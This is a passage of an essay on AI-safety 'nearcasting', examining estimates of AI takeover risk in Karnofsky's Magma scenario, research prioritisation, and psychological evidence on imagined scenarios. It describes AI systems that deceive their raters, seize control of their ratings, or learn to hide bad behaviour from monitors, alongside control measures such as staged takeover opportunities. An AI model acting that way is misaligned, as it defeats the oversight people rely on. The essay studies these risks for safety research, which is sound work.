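| A theoretical insight that nobody foresees | 10% |
| Something like agent foundations, a mathematical theory of goal-directed reasoning | 5% |
| A combination of known techniques that seems improvised but works completely | 5% |
| AI systems help people read a model's internal workings, then people redirect it towards human values | 5% |

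Only the last two rows, 10 points out of 25, come from extending existing techniques. Although he had been asked to assume current methods, the other 15 points depend on new theory, which he expected AI systems to help produce.

His co-author gave a 10–60% chance that AI would follow its developers' intentions by default, without months of extra work. She thought alignment might be fairly easy, as it is easy to have an obedient dog. But the AI systems of 2022 did not reliably do what people intended, and most training gives no particular reason to expect AI to hit such a narrow target. If AI did not follow its developers' intentions by default, she gave Magma a 50% chance of having useful AI assistants for its safety work. She put the chance of success at 50–90% with them and 10% without them.

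Using the middle of each range, Magma's chance of success after a bad default is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40, and the total is

0.35 + 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.61.

She used the whole ranges in her own calculation and got 56%. More than half of the 61% comes from the possibility that the default is fine, so if assuming current methods makes alignment look easier than it is, her estimate would be affected much more than Lifland's.

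They also set different standards for success. She assumed for simplicity that it is enough for AI to do what its developers intend. Lifland was more than 95% confident that Magma would eventually need an AI that people could trust with complete control of the future, which is much harder to build. Part of the gap between 25% and 56% therefore comes from these different standards rather than from how well any technique works.

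Neither of them regarded these numbers as firm. Lifland expected that after several months of full-time thought his estimate would be between 10% and 50%, and she gave a range of 42–78% for hers. They also estimated how much would change if half of the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, disappeared. Lifland thought Magma would lose 3% of its chance of success, dropping from 25% to about 24.3%, and she thought it would lose 0.4%. Lifland's reason was that success depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be. People who believed that a little more work would make known techniques sufficient would be unlikely to give such low figures.

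Lifland added that his 25% relied on Magma being fairly cautious and having at least six months.

### Success without the careful actors

*Success without dignity*, Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky, puts the chance of avoiding takeover above 10%. That estimate doesn't rely on the careful actors, so it partly tests how much they matter.

He thought it plausible that AI of roughly human ability would be easy to align, but also plausible that it would be extremely hard. It might be easy because companies could have ordinary commercial reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits, to rate their systems accurately, and because a system of only human ability might struggle to fool even a basic audit. If alignment did prove easy, aligned systems could outnumber misaligned ones. The aligned systems could then do safety research, strengthen computer security or help demonstrate the danger to governments before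 anyone built something much more capable.

Karnofsky considered three main objections: AI might jump far beyond its supervisors too quickly; even human-level ability might bring ambitious goals with it; or a few misaligned systems might be able to cause a catastrophe despite being outnumbered. He thought each was less than 50% likely, but his hopeful picture holds only if all three are wrong. If each has a 40% chance of being right and they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.6³, or about 22%. That fits his claim of "more than 10%", but it is much less comforting than the fact that each objection is probably mistaken.

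He expected society's handling of AI to look like a "dumpster fire", with silly decisions and good measures left unused, but he denied that this makes catastrophe certain. A bednet full of holes may still help, and the person under it may not get malaria. He admitted that he was only sketching things that could work, and that others could easily name ways they might fail.

One reader replied that people who introduce a revolutionary technology have almost never foreseen its long-term effects, citing social media and the food industry. On this view, humanity has never controlled technological progress, so a good outcome requires a radical improvement and can't come from luck alone. The examples only partly support the reader's case, because the harm from social media and processed food fell far short of ending civilisation, which is roughly the messy survival Karnofsky had in mind. But the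 reader also wanted sane and compassionate people to end up in charge, while Karnofsky's post was only about avoiding takeover.

Another reader worried that a single misaligned system could launch a self-copying space probe that nobody could catch. The reply was that a missile could probably catch it, since the probe has to slow down to land and the missile doesn't. The AI would also have to build the probe and get it onto a rocket unnoticed.

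A later exchange under the post is more relevant to current methods. One commenter argued that alignment had turned out easier than people had feared, because language models learn a lot about human values from ordinary text. Another agreed that the models know what makes people happy but said that the hard part is making them care. Models trained on human writing pick up ambition and competitiveness along with kindness, and the record of dictators suggests that people with unchecked power often treat others badly. People can easily mistake a model's fluent account of human values for good intentions, which is one way current methods could make alignment look easier than it is.

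Karnofsky's published odds don't show how much his optimism depends on careful actors. In the nearcast, he had little sympathy for estimates that put the chance of success below 10%, and in the post with fewer careful actors, he again put it above 10%. His estimate could have dropped from, say, 50% to 15% without contradicting either statement.

### Which way the bias runs

The evidence does not show that assuming current methods makes alignment look easier. Cotra and Karnofsky both thought those methods lead to disaster by default, and an early date makes things worse. The assumptions about caution and delay do raise the odds of success, as Karnofsky and Lifland acknowledged. A nearcast that makes all of these assumptions can therefore understate or overstate the overall risk, depending partly on the reader's timeline.

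Suppose Magma has a 40% chance of success in the nearcast. If AI arrives early but the company is careless or has no time to spare, the chance is 10%. If the careful company and its spare months turn up in only a fifth of early arrivals, success given early arrival is

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16.

Suppose also that success is 50% if AI arrives late. A reader who gives early arrival a 30% chance gets

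0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.40

overall, so the nearcast's figure happens to be right for her, because its kind assumptions and its unkind date cancel out. A reader who gives early arrival an 80% chance gets

0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.23,

and for her the same figure is nearly twice too high. The charge of false optimism is thus most serious for readers who think the nearcast's date is realistic. They have the most reason to ask whether the leading company would really be careful, and whether it would really have the time.

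## Does the assumption steer research toward methods that are ready now?

An analyst can judge the danger from AI correctly and still fund the wrong work. Suppose she correctly puts the chance of an AI takeover at 30%. She can pay for a better test for deception, which companies could use by next spring, or for a theory of how AI systems form goals, which would take eight years. That estimate doesn't help her choose, because she needs to know how much each project would reduce the risk. If she asks only what Magma could use within a year, she will reject the theory at once.

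One funder who reasons this way does little harm, but if most funders do, the eight-year project may not get started, even if many of them expect transformative AI to take more than eight years.

### Familiar AI, unfinished remedies

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for assuming known methods six years before Karnofsky named nearcasting. *Prosaic AI alignment* (2016) is about AGI that can match human behaviour and is built without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Christiano put the chance that someone would build such a system at more than 10%, and he saw no reason to delay alignment work until it existed. He thought researchers might work several times faster once they had the system, but he didn't expect the details of its design to help them understand a problem they had no idea how to solve.

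He also worked out the most researchers could gain by learning those details first. Suppose the system could have any of several designs, each needs a completely different approach to alignment, and the most likely one has a 40% chance. Researchers who prepare for that design have a 60% chance of wasting their work. If they knew the design in advance, their work would always be useful, so it would be worth at most 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as much on average. The factor is smaller if some of the work carries over from one design to another.

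Christiano thought that if developers never built prosaic AGI, whatever they built instead would probably share many of its techniques, so part of the work would still apply. He added that even researchers who were sure a major new idea was coming could learn a lot by practising on a concrete model.

Even if Christiano's assumption held, the research might fail, since some researchers suspected that nobody could align a prosaic system. He doubted that they could know this, because they would have to rule out every possible solution. If alignment were impossible, strong evidence of that would be very valuable, because it would show that developers could not catch up on safety after building the system and would have to coordinate to avoid catastrophe. If alignment were very easy, researchers should be able to solve it quickly and move on.

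Assuming that AI will be built with known methods does not by itself favour remedies that are ready now. Christiano made that assumption, but he described the alignment proposals of 2016, which nobody could yet write code for, as research projects with unpredictable and possibly long timetables. He later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose theorists look for techniques that would work even in the worst case. A researcher can therefore assume current methods and still spend a decade on theory, unless she also assumes an early date.

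### Choosing research by nearcast

Shlegeris, whose 2023 talk reused Magma, did assume that AI happens very soon. He asked himself what technical research he could do now that would improve Magma's plan for aligning its systems, and he listed four restrictions of scope in that question:

- A company ends up in Magma's situation.
- The company is sensible about alignment.
- Its plan resembles the one he expected, in which AI systems help people judge other systems' work and developers stage fake opportunities for a takeover to see whether a system takes them.
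- Technical research now is the right way for him to help.

He was comfortable with the first and third. He most doubted that the company would be sensible. If companies ignore good techniques, inventing more techniques achieves little, and he might do better to spend his time getting companies to act more reasonably. He was also unsure whether he should be doing technical research at all.

Shlegeris then sorted research projects by the reason for expecting a finished project to help.

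| Class | Why a finished project would help | Example he gave |
|---|---|---|
| Ready to go | Developers would obviously use it if they had to align AGI today | Training AI systems to point out flaws in other systems' answers |
| Worst-case techniques | It would work whatever the facts about future systems turn out to be | ARC's theoretical work |
| Gain of function | It would show models misbehaving in ways close to those people fear | ARC's separate work on evaluating models |
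| Low-hanging fruit | It seems relevant and is cheap to try | A few months' search for a model's hidden knowledge in its internal activity |
| Big if true | It would help enormously if it worked | Reading and editing a model's internal states |

A ready technique has already worked on an existing model, but its value to Magma depends on how closely Magma's systems resemble that model. A worst-case technique relies on little more than developers using machine learning, so it would still apply after most changes to the scenario, but it may not exist when Magma needs it. Shlegeris saw a case for both kinds of technique.

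He also asked whether a technique would be in the company's plan anyway. For example, he thought almost anyone would come up with the idea of using AI to help check AI. Researchers add little by working on something companies would have done anyway, which is a reason against choosing some of the readiest methods.

However, Shlegeris expected his priorities to change as AGI approached. He thought there would probably be too little time left for worst-case theory and for research that was "big if true". Demonstrations of real misbehaviour would make experiments that need few resources more useful, because researchers could see whether a trick fixed the problem. Someone who assumes that transformative AI is a year away is in effect adopting the priorities he expected to have near the end.

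Shlegeris admitted that thinking about the Magma scenario may not have improved his research much. He guessed that it had made his previous year's work perhaps twice as good, but not wildly better. He might have done about as well by deciding that it would be nice to know what happens inside neural networks and then doing good science. He planned to keep choosing projects this way, though he said it could be a mistake. His admission weakens the case for choosing research by nearcast, but it also weakens the charge that nearcasts steer research toward methods that are ready now. If he would have done much the same research without the scenario, it can't have steered him far.

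### Working where trial and error fails

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, published *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* on 30 August 2022, the same month as Karnofsky's first nearcasts. His argument applies to anyone who favours techniques that already work, though he didn't mention the nearcasts. Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argued that if this works for alignment, humanity probably survives anyway. In his view, AI kills everyone mostly in worlds where trial and error fails, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on those.

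Trial and error could fail because capabilities jump suddenly or because an AI behaves well only to deceive people, but Wentworth spent more time on ordinary reasons. In one example, a software executive rewards programmers for reducing the number of error messages on a manager's dashboard. The programmers stop their code from reporting errors, so the product slowly gets worse while the manager sees nothing to fix. Wentworth thought that training AI on human feedback has the same problem, because it favours mistakes that people overlook. Cotra and Karnofsky gave Magma this kind of training method.

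Tests also can't reveal a problem that never arises during testing. In another example, a man asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for his house. It works perfectly, and he shares the plans without asking whether people could easily turn it into a bomb. A second AI might warn him, but Wentworth doubted that a warning helps someone who lacks the knowledge to judge it. He imagined a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One AI says the powder will explode, and another says the process is a ceremony that lets people see distant places. The lord can't tell which is right, even if the AIs debate it. Karnofsky's central remedy, AI systems that check one another, could fail in the same way.

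Wentworth's conclusion doesn't quite follow, because greater danger doesn't guarantee greater leverage here, just as it doesn't for early arrival. Suppose alignment could be easy, middling or hard, and a team can spend a year on either ready methods or long-range theory. All the numbers below are invented, and the gains are the percentage points the team would add to the chance of survival.

| World | Probability | Survival without the team | Gain from ready methods | Gain from finished theory |
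|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 98% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Middling | 35% | 60% | 4 | 1 |
| Hard | 25% | 5% | 0.2 | 3 |

The expected gain from ready methods is

0.40 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 1.65 points,

and from theory it is

0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.10 points.

As Wentworth says, extra work changes little in the easy world. The hard world also accounts for about 62% of the total danger. Ready methods still do better overall because of the middling world, where trial and error works if people do enough of it in time. If the probability is 15% for the middling world and 45% for the hard one, theory does better, with 1.50 points to 0.89 for ready methods. With the easy world fixed at 40%, the two do equally well when the middling world's probability is about 26%. People who disagree about Wentworth's advice may therefore disagree about how likely a middling world is, or about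 whether theory would help in a hard one.

An early date matters because theory helps only if someone finishes it in time. In the version where theory wins, it stays ahead only if the chance of finishing in time is at least 0.89 / 1.50, or about 59%. For an eight-year project, that chance is close to zero if arrival is a year away. So a funder who accepts Wentworth's view of the danger but assumes arrival within a year will still choose ready methods.

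The table treats the difficulty of each world as fixed, but researchers can sometimes make a hard problem easier to practise on. They can't wait for a real takeover to learn from, but they may be able to provoke a small, harmless version in the laboratory, which is the aim of Shlegeris's gain-of-function research. This could move some probability from the hard world to the middling one, though it would help less with dangers that nobody has thought to look for, as with the fusion generator.

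*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, an October 2025 response to Wentworth, explores whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and, through careful iteration, work towards one that accepts it everywhere. Its author expects that an attempt to build a superintelligence of this kind would probably fail.

### Leaving the theory for AI to finish

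Vladimir Nesov argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that theoretical work is worth doing even if advanced AI will probably arrive soon, because people can hand unfinished theory to AI systems once those systems can do research. Even a very incomplete theory would help people direct that research and rely less on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov had in mind agent foundations and decision theory, which might have no practical use for decades without AI's help.

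In the example above, the theory needs a 59% chance of being ready in time. Suppose people have a 5% chance of finishing it, and AI has a 60% chance if they don't. The total is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.62,

so theory is narrowly ahead again. But if AI would have produced the same theory from scratch 30% of the time, the team's work adds only 32 percentage points to the chance of having it, and ready methods win easily. Nesov's argument therefore depends on how much a human head start improves what the AI does. Lifland's estimate for Magma gives it some support, since more than half of his 25% chance of success came from new theory that he expected AI to help produce.

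Someone must also put the AI to work on the theory. One reader pointed out that company leaders may decide what their AI researchers study, so theorists would need to convince those leaders that the theory is worth pursuing. Another replied that outsiders could do the work as long as at least one company sells access to a model close to the best. But companies could stop selling their most capable models, and if progress sped up enough, even a model ninety days behind the best could be much weaker.

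Other readers doubted that the unfinished theory would be worth the effort. One thought that short timelines cut the value of long-range research by a factor of about ten, because it takes time away from work on existing systems or on policy. A mistaken theory could also send AI researchers in the wrong direction. Another reader objected that the AI would be misaligned and couldn't be trusted with the job.

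That last objection is serious, since the theory is meant to help make AI trustworthy. It is less serious if people can check the AI's results without trusting it, as they can check a mathematical proof. So a theorist who expects AI to take over this work soon has more reason to work on ways of checking answers and to explain clearly which questions matter. She also has reason to put off projects that need a lot of engineering, because AI may soon make that engineering easy.

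### A plan that is ready at any time

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) reach a similar focus on current methods in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, without assuming that powerful AI will arrive early. They are highly uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that by 2030 developers will build AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They conclude that a leading developer needs an "anytime" approach of safety measures that it can put in place quickly whenever they become necessary.

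Nearcasts therefore concentrate on measures that fit the way companies already train and run their models. Developers would use AI to help people supervise AI, train systems on cases likely to make them fail, and monitor the systems' behavior. They would also limit a system's access to computers and data, as they would for an employee who might be a spy.

People can adopt an anytime plan without predicting when AGI will arrive, just as households buy fire extinguishers without predicting when a fire will start. They need only think that early arrival is likely enough to justify the work. They also have to keep the plan up to date, since measures designed for the models of 2025 may not suit those of 2028. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends evaluation standards and monitoring as worthwhile on many timelines, but warns that much of the preparation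 it describes may not be ready in time on the shortest credible ones.

A developer with an anytime plan doesn't have to put all its effort into ready methods. Shah and colleagues leave foundational research out of their plan, but say it is also worth investing in slower work that could provide more safety, including agent foundations and formal mathematical methods. They consider their focus appropriate for a leading developer's main safety work. A university department or an independent funder could reasonably choose differently.

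Their plan also depends on the assumption, which Wentworth doubts, that AI's general capabilities won't jump far ahead without a large increase in computing power or research effort. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, but developers could test their safety measures at each step and correct mistakes. Even if the assumption holds, problems could stay hidden, because developers can improve a system gradually and still train it to make mistakes that people overlook. Shah and colleagues recognise part of this danger, warning that if developers use a monitor's findings to train a system, the system may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

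### How researchers divide their effort

It is hard to say whether safety research as a whole favours early arrival. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord urged governments and academics to prepare more for early arrival, but he thought people already working on AI safety were preparing for it strongly and might even be betting on it. He wasn't sure, because it is hard to know everything the field is doing. Some people see the opposite imbalance and think much current work is most useful if transformative AI is more than fifteen years away.

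Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He argued that people who take later dates seriously should be less excited about approaches tailored to today's world. Nine years before he wrote, developers had no large language models, and he expected the next nine years to change AI's core technologies again. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in August 2026, he agreed that preparing for early arrival is more concrete and neglected, but still recommended a balanced portfolio.

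Others give more weight to that concreteness. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, argues that people can nearcast early arrival better than late arrival, and so can act on it more effectively. He tentatively suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's timeline, so someone who gives a 30% chance to arrival by 2031 would plan for 2031. Forethought considers detailed plans based on techniques that are ready now most valuable if arrival is early. These are good reasons to do some of this work, but they also make it easy to do too much. A funder can easily see how a test for deception would help Magma, and may undervalue a theory only because its use is harder to picture.

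Delaney wrote that it could be interesting to analyse how much of the safety community's effort goes toward each timeline. One of his readers proposed a table roughly rating how useful each kind of work would be for each arrival date.

The result would depend on who classified the research. In 2023, Shlegeris put research on models' internal workings among the expensive long shots. Two years later, Nesov wrote that it might plausibly have short-term uses, while Shah and colleagues wrote that it still needed significant investment in basic science. If a fifth of safety researchers worked on it, moving them from one column to another would change the measured split by 20 percentage points.

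## Why an assumed scenario comes to seem likely

A funder who can easily picture how a test for deception would help Magma may start to think that some company will soon be in Magma's position. Karnofsky's nearcast gives her no reason to think so, because he assumed that position. But since the 1970s psychologists have found that people who imagine or explain a possible event often then rate it as more likely. Their experiments were about elections, floods and everyday encounters, so they apply to nearcasts only by analogy. A few recent studies used material about AI, but none tested a nearcast.

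### Imagining an outcome

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then gave Carter a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted, so even the original evidence was mixed.

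Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the event they had imagined, but this made no further difference. He attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

Derek Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments of this kind and proposed another account. People who explain or imagine a possibility temporarily assume it is true and check how well it fits the evidence. This assumption shapes how they frame the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what information they look for, at the expense of the alternatives. He concluded that any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true raises their confidence in it. Tešić and Hahn also say that studies consistently find that explaining an event increases confidence in it.

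Koehler's account fits nearcasting closely, since the method consists of treating a hypothesis as true. If he is right, even a dry nearcast with no characters could make its scenario seem more likely. The author would be most exposed, because she may reason from the assumption for months, while a reader spends an hour on it. She could become more confident in the assumption without learning anything new. This route from acceptance to belief is different from reading a lopsided sample of the news.

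Repetition may add to the effect. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students imagine 90 future encounters with people they knew, in familiar places. The next day the students imagined half of them four times and the rest once, then rated the plausibility of each encounter from 1 to 5.

| Type of encounter | Average rating after one repetition | Average rating after four repetitions |
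|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The rise for neutral encounters was too small to be statistically significant. But an AI takeover is not a neutral event, and Karnofsky returned to Magma in several posts, so his readers had some of the same repeated exposure. However, the students' ratings stayed below the middle of the scale even after four repetitions. The experimenters also asked about plausibility rather than likelihood, because they feared that students would call nearly all such specific events unlikely.

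### When detail raises an estimate

A nearcast also links its events by cause and effect. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested how such links affect probability estimates in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In July 1982 they asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, about events in 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations between the two powers. The forecasters also answered a pair of questions about oil, and 245 Canadian students had earlier answered a pair about floods.

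| Event alone | Average estimate | Event with a possible cause | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US–Soviet relations | 0.14% | Russian invasion of Poland, and suspension | 0.47% |
| 30% drop in American oil consumption | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices, and the same drop | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | Californian earthquake that causes such a flood | 3.1% |

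The averages are geometric means. In every row, the longer description got the higher estimate, although it cannot be more probable than the shorter one. An invasion followed by a suspension of relations is just one way for a suspension to happen.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. The first figure is higher, and people who start from it overestimate the second. A nearcast makes this mistake easy because its author supplies the first figure. Suppose an author puts the chance of takeover at 50% if her conditions hold, and a reader gives those conditions a 10% chance. The reader should put the chance of both at 5%. If the reader starts from 50% and adjusts only halfway to 5%, the result is 27.5%, more than five times the correct figure.

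One objection is that no individual forecaster gave contradictory answers, because each saw only one version of a question. The mention of Poland may have reminded one group of a danger that the other overlooked, in which case the group with the shorter question made the mistake. This may explain part of the result, but Tversky and Kahneman also found the error when one person compared both statements. They asked 115 students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, and 58% chose the second. When the question instead paired one man's heart attack with another man's age, the figure fell to 29%, so the link between age and heart attacks caused much of the error.

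The objection still matters for nearcasts because readers can learn from them. A person who had never considered that human ratings might train an AI to deceive its raters has a good reason to raise her estimate of the chance of takeover given Magma's situation. Her estimate of the overall risk should then rise too, but she has no new reason to think that transformative AI is a year away. To separate learning from the effect of imagination, an experimenter would therefore have to ask readers, before and after they read, both how likely they think takeover is and when they expect transformative AI.

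### Weaker and more recent evidence

Bø and Wolff (2020), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, found no effect of vivid imagination on perceived risk. Half of their 170 students imagined personal episodes, such as driving into a flooded road, while the others thought in general terms about how floods and extreme temperatures might become more frequent. Both groups rated the risk about equally. This is weaker evidence against Carroll than it appears, because both groups had thought about the same dangers. The students also rated how risky it would be *if* they experienced more floods, which assumes the floods happen. But Bø and Wolff also found no effect in an earlier study of terror attacks, which included comparison groups that did not think about the future in either way.

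A scenario may also affect readers without changing their estimates. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou et al., 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which people spent several minutes writing, with an AI system's help, about their own lives after cuts to science funding (1,007 participants) or a cyberattack on satellites (894). Compared with people who read a ready-made story, they felt the risk was closer to their own lives, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Support for related policies rose by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. People can feel close to a risk without thinking it likely, so a reader might finish a nearcast more worried about early arrival and more willing to fund work on it, but with the same timeline.

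The most relevant AI study does not clearly support the idea that a vivid scenario changes experts' minds. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and randomly assigned each of them one of four short readings: an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid near-future scenario; a warning by Stuart Russell; a warning by Bill Joy; or a magazine article about AI that avoided both AGI and existential risk. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading, including "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect from any of the texts.

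Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text if evenly divided, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. They spent less than five minutes on the passage and gave no probabilities or dates. Aschenbrenner was arguing that AGI would probably come soon, whereas readers of a nearcast only have to suppose it.

Members of the public may change their estimates more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Among those who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. The audience heard arguments and a two-sided conversation, so the change may have little to do with imagination.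 The survey asked about extinction or severe disempowerment from *unimpeded* AI development, but the paper's summary omits that condition and gives the median answer, 70%, as the probability of existential risk from advanced AI.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments that showed 10,800 people headlines about AI, some of them about catastrophe. Respondents were still much more concerned about AI's immediate risks than about existential ones. But a headline leaves less to imagine than a long story about a company, so it is a poor substitute for one, and concern about a risk is different from an estimate of its likelihood.

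### The writing choices that invite misreading

Cotra's and Karnofsky's posts have several features that the experiments suggest could make a scenario seem more likely. The most obvious is detail. The company and its model have names, Magma and Alex, and Magma has a deadline and a lead stated in months. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky warns futurists about adding details like these. When a futurist brings China into a story about an arms race, Yudkowsky asks how he knows that it will be China.

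Alex also has a motive. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to rank four conclusions that the police might reach about a secretive businessman, with 1 as the most likely. In one version, the fourth conclusion was that he had killed an employee, and its average rank was 3.17. In another, it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, and its average rank was 2.90. Adding the motive made the conclusion seem more likely, even though it excluded killings for any other reason. They found that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely and would not have occurred to the reader immediately. Cotra's explanation of why Alex might seize control of its own ratings fits that description well.

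None of these experimenters varied the use of the present tense or the number of caveats. Still, it is reasonable to expect that readers will forget a condition more often when they see fewer reminders of it. A reader who follows a link to a later paragraph will miss Karnofsky's announcement that he would give fewer caveats, and one who saw it may not remember it twenty pages later. Karnofsky also called the scenario his "most easily-accessible picture" of events, and according to Carroll, people misuse ease of access as a guide to probability.

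Authors still have a good reason to write concretely, because a vague scenario doesn't yield much advice. If we know only that an organisation may one day face a difficult choice about a powerful system, we can tell it to be careful and little else. If we assume Magma has at least six months to spare, we can ask which tests fit into that time. Details also make a scenario easier to criticise. Lifland and his co-author could argue that a lead of 6 to 24 months is unlikely only because Karnofsky had committed himself to a number. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

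Some details don't make a scenario less probable. Karnofsky's "Magma" stands for any leading AI company, so the name doesn't affect how likely his scenario is. The company's assumed lead does matter, because some of his advice fails without it. An author can keep details like the name for clarity and state how likely she thinks the others are.

She can also make the probabilities easier to follow by stating them as frequencies. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many errors of this kind disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. With the numbers used above, she could write that about ten of every hundred ways the future might go fit her scenario, and that a takeover happens in five of those ten. Readers can then see that she hasn't yet said anything about the other ninety.

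Another known way to weaken the effect is to have people imagine or explain a different outcome as well. This fits Koehler's view that the effect comes from neglecting alternatives. For a nearcast, the alternative should change the assumed condition. A second ending in which Magma succeeds would still leave readers picturing an AI company in the near future, while an equally detailed story set in 2045 would make them picture a later date. Karnofsky's plan to relax his assumptions about date and method would have done this if he had carried it further. No one appears to have tested either remedy on AI scenarios.

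### A climate scenario called business as usual

RCP8.5, a standard pathway in climate modelling, shows that people can forget a scenario is conditional even when it isn't presented as a story. Its designers wanted a high-emissions scenario, and it includes a dramatic expansion of coal use. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) notes that researchers and popular writers nevertheless widely described it as "business as usual". According to Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, a sizeable share of recent climate impact studies had focused on this pathway, and the label suggested that it was the likely result if society made no concerted effort to cut emissions.

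Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, urged people to stop using the worst-case scenario as the most likely outcome. Other climate scientists disagreed about how much this mattered. Gavin (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, a post on the blog RealClimate, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual", as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had already suggested, but found the point "not very substantive". Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, complained that a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid emission cuts had relied heavily on an earlier piece by Hausfather. Correcting an exaggerated probability can therefore give others an excuse to ignore the danger altogether, and critics of nearcasts run a similar risk.

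Others defended the pathway as realistic. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, reported that it matched total past emissions to within 1%, and argued that it was also the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. But neither RCP8.5 nor a milder pathway, RCP4.5, closely fits the International Energy Agency's projection for policies already in place. Projected total emissions by 2050 are about 235 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide below RCP8.5 and about 386 billion tonnes above RCP4.5. Critics replied that newer intermediate scenarios fit much better.

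Everyone in this dispute could accept the impact studies themselves, because a study of harvests under RCP8.5 can be sound even if emissions never get that high, just as an analysis of Magma can be sound if no such company ever exists. The trouble came from a label that implied a probability and from frequent use, which made one pathway look like the default. Writers on AI could repeat the problem by citing one early-arrival scenario so often that it becomes the standard background for other work. The dispute does not show how many readers were misled, because the participants argued about how the pathway was presented and did not measure what readers believed.

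### The election now-cast

The Salon headline that Lumley criticised shows that at least one journalist read the election now-cast as a forecast, but not how common the mistake was. The now-cast was misread even though it had almost none of the features that psychologists say make an assumed scenario seem likely. It had no plot and no characters, its condition was plainly false, and real forecasts appeared next to it. Salon's writer made the mistake just by reporting a number without its condition. A nearcast with no names or vivid details could therefore still have its conclusions quoted as predictions, unless it states the condition in the same sentence as the number.

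## How nearcasts and similar scenarios have been read

Nobody appears to have asked readers of the Magma posts what they thought Karnofsky was predicting. Evidence of how people read AI nearcasts comes mostly from their writers' warnings and regrets, along with some readers' comments. There is much more evidence for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, but its authors intended it as a forecast, so its readers made somewhat different mistakes.

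Readers can mistake an assumption for a prediction, or think that an author is happy with a plan meant for an emergency. They can also reject a sound analysis because they doubt its date. If the author is predicting something, readers can mistake the prediction for a storytelling device.

### Warnings about the Magma scenario

When Lifland and his co-author reworked Karnofsky's plan for Magma in 2022, they warned that any single story of this kind is unlikely to match reality and that such stories "will be taken too seriously". They also said they would regret it if anyone mistook their document for a promising way to reduce the risk from AI, because they expected many of its strategies to fail.

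They didn't name anyone who had made either mistake. In the replies to Karnofsky's *Success without dignity*, no reader took him to be predicting a date. But people who comment under a long technical post are more likely than most to have noticed its assumptions. Someone who read only the heading about very powerful AI coming "soon" in his January 2023 post, without opening the box, had little reason to comment.

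### A plan for dire circumstances

In a preface to the published transcript of his 2023 talk about Magma, Shlegeris wrote that his attitude in the talk now seemed to him "way too blasé". He had calmly presented a plan as a sensible way for a company to proceed, yet he thought that if AI companies followed that kind of plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years, there was a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover. He believed no company should impose a risk of that size on the world just to have the technology a decade sooner.

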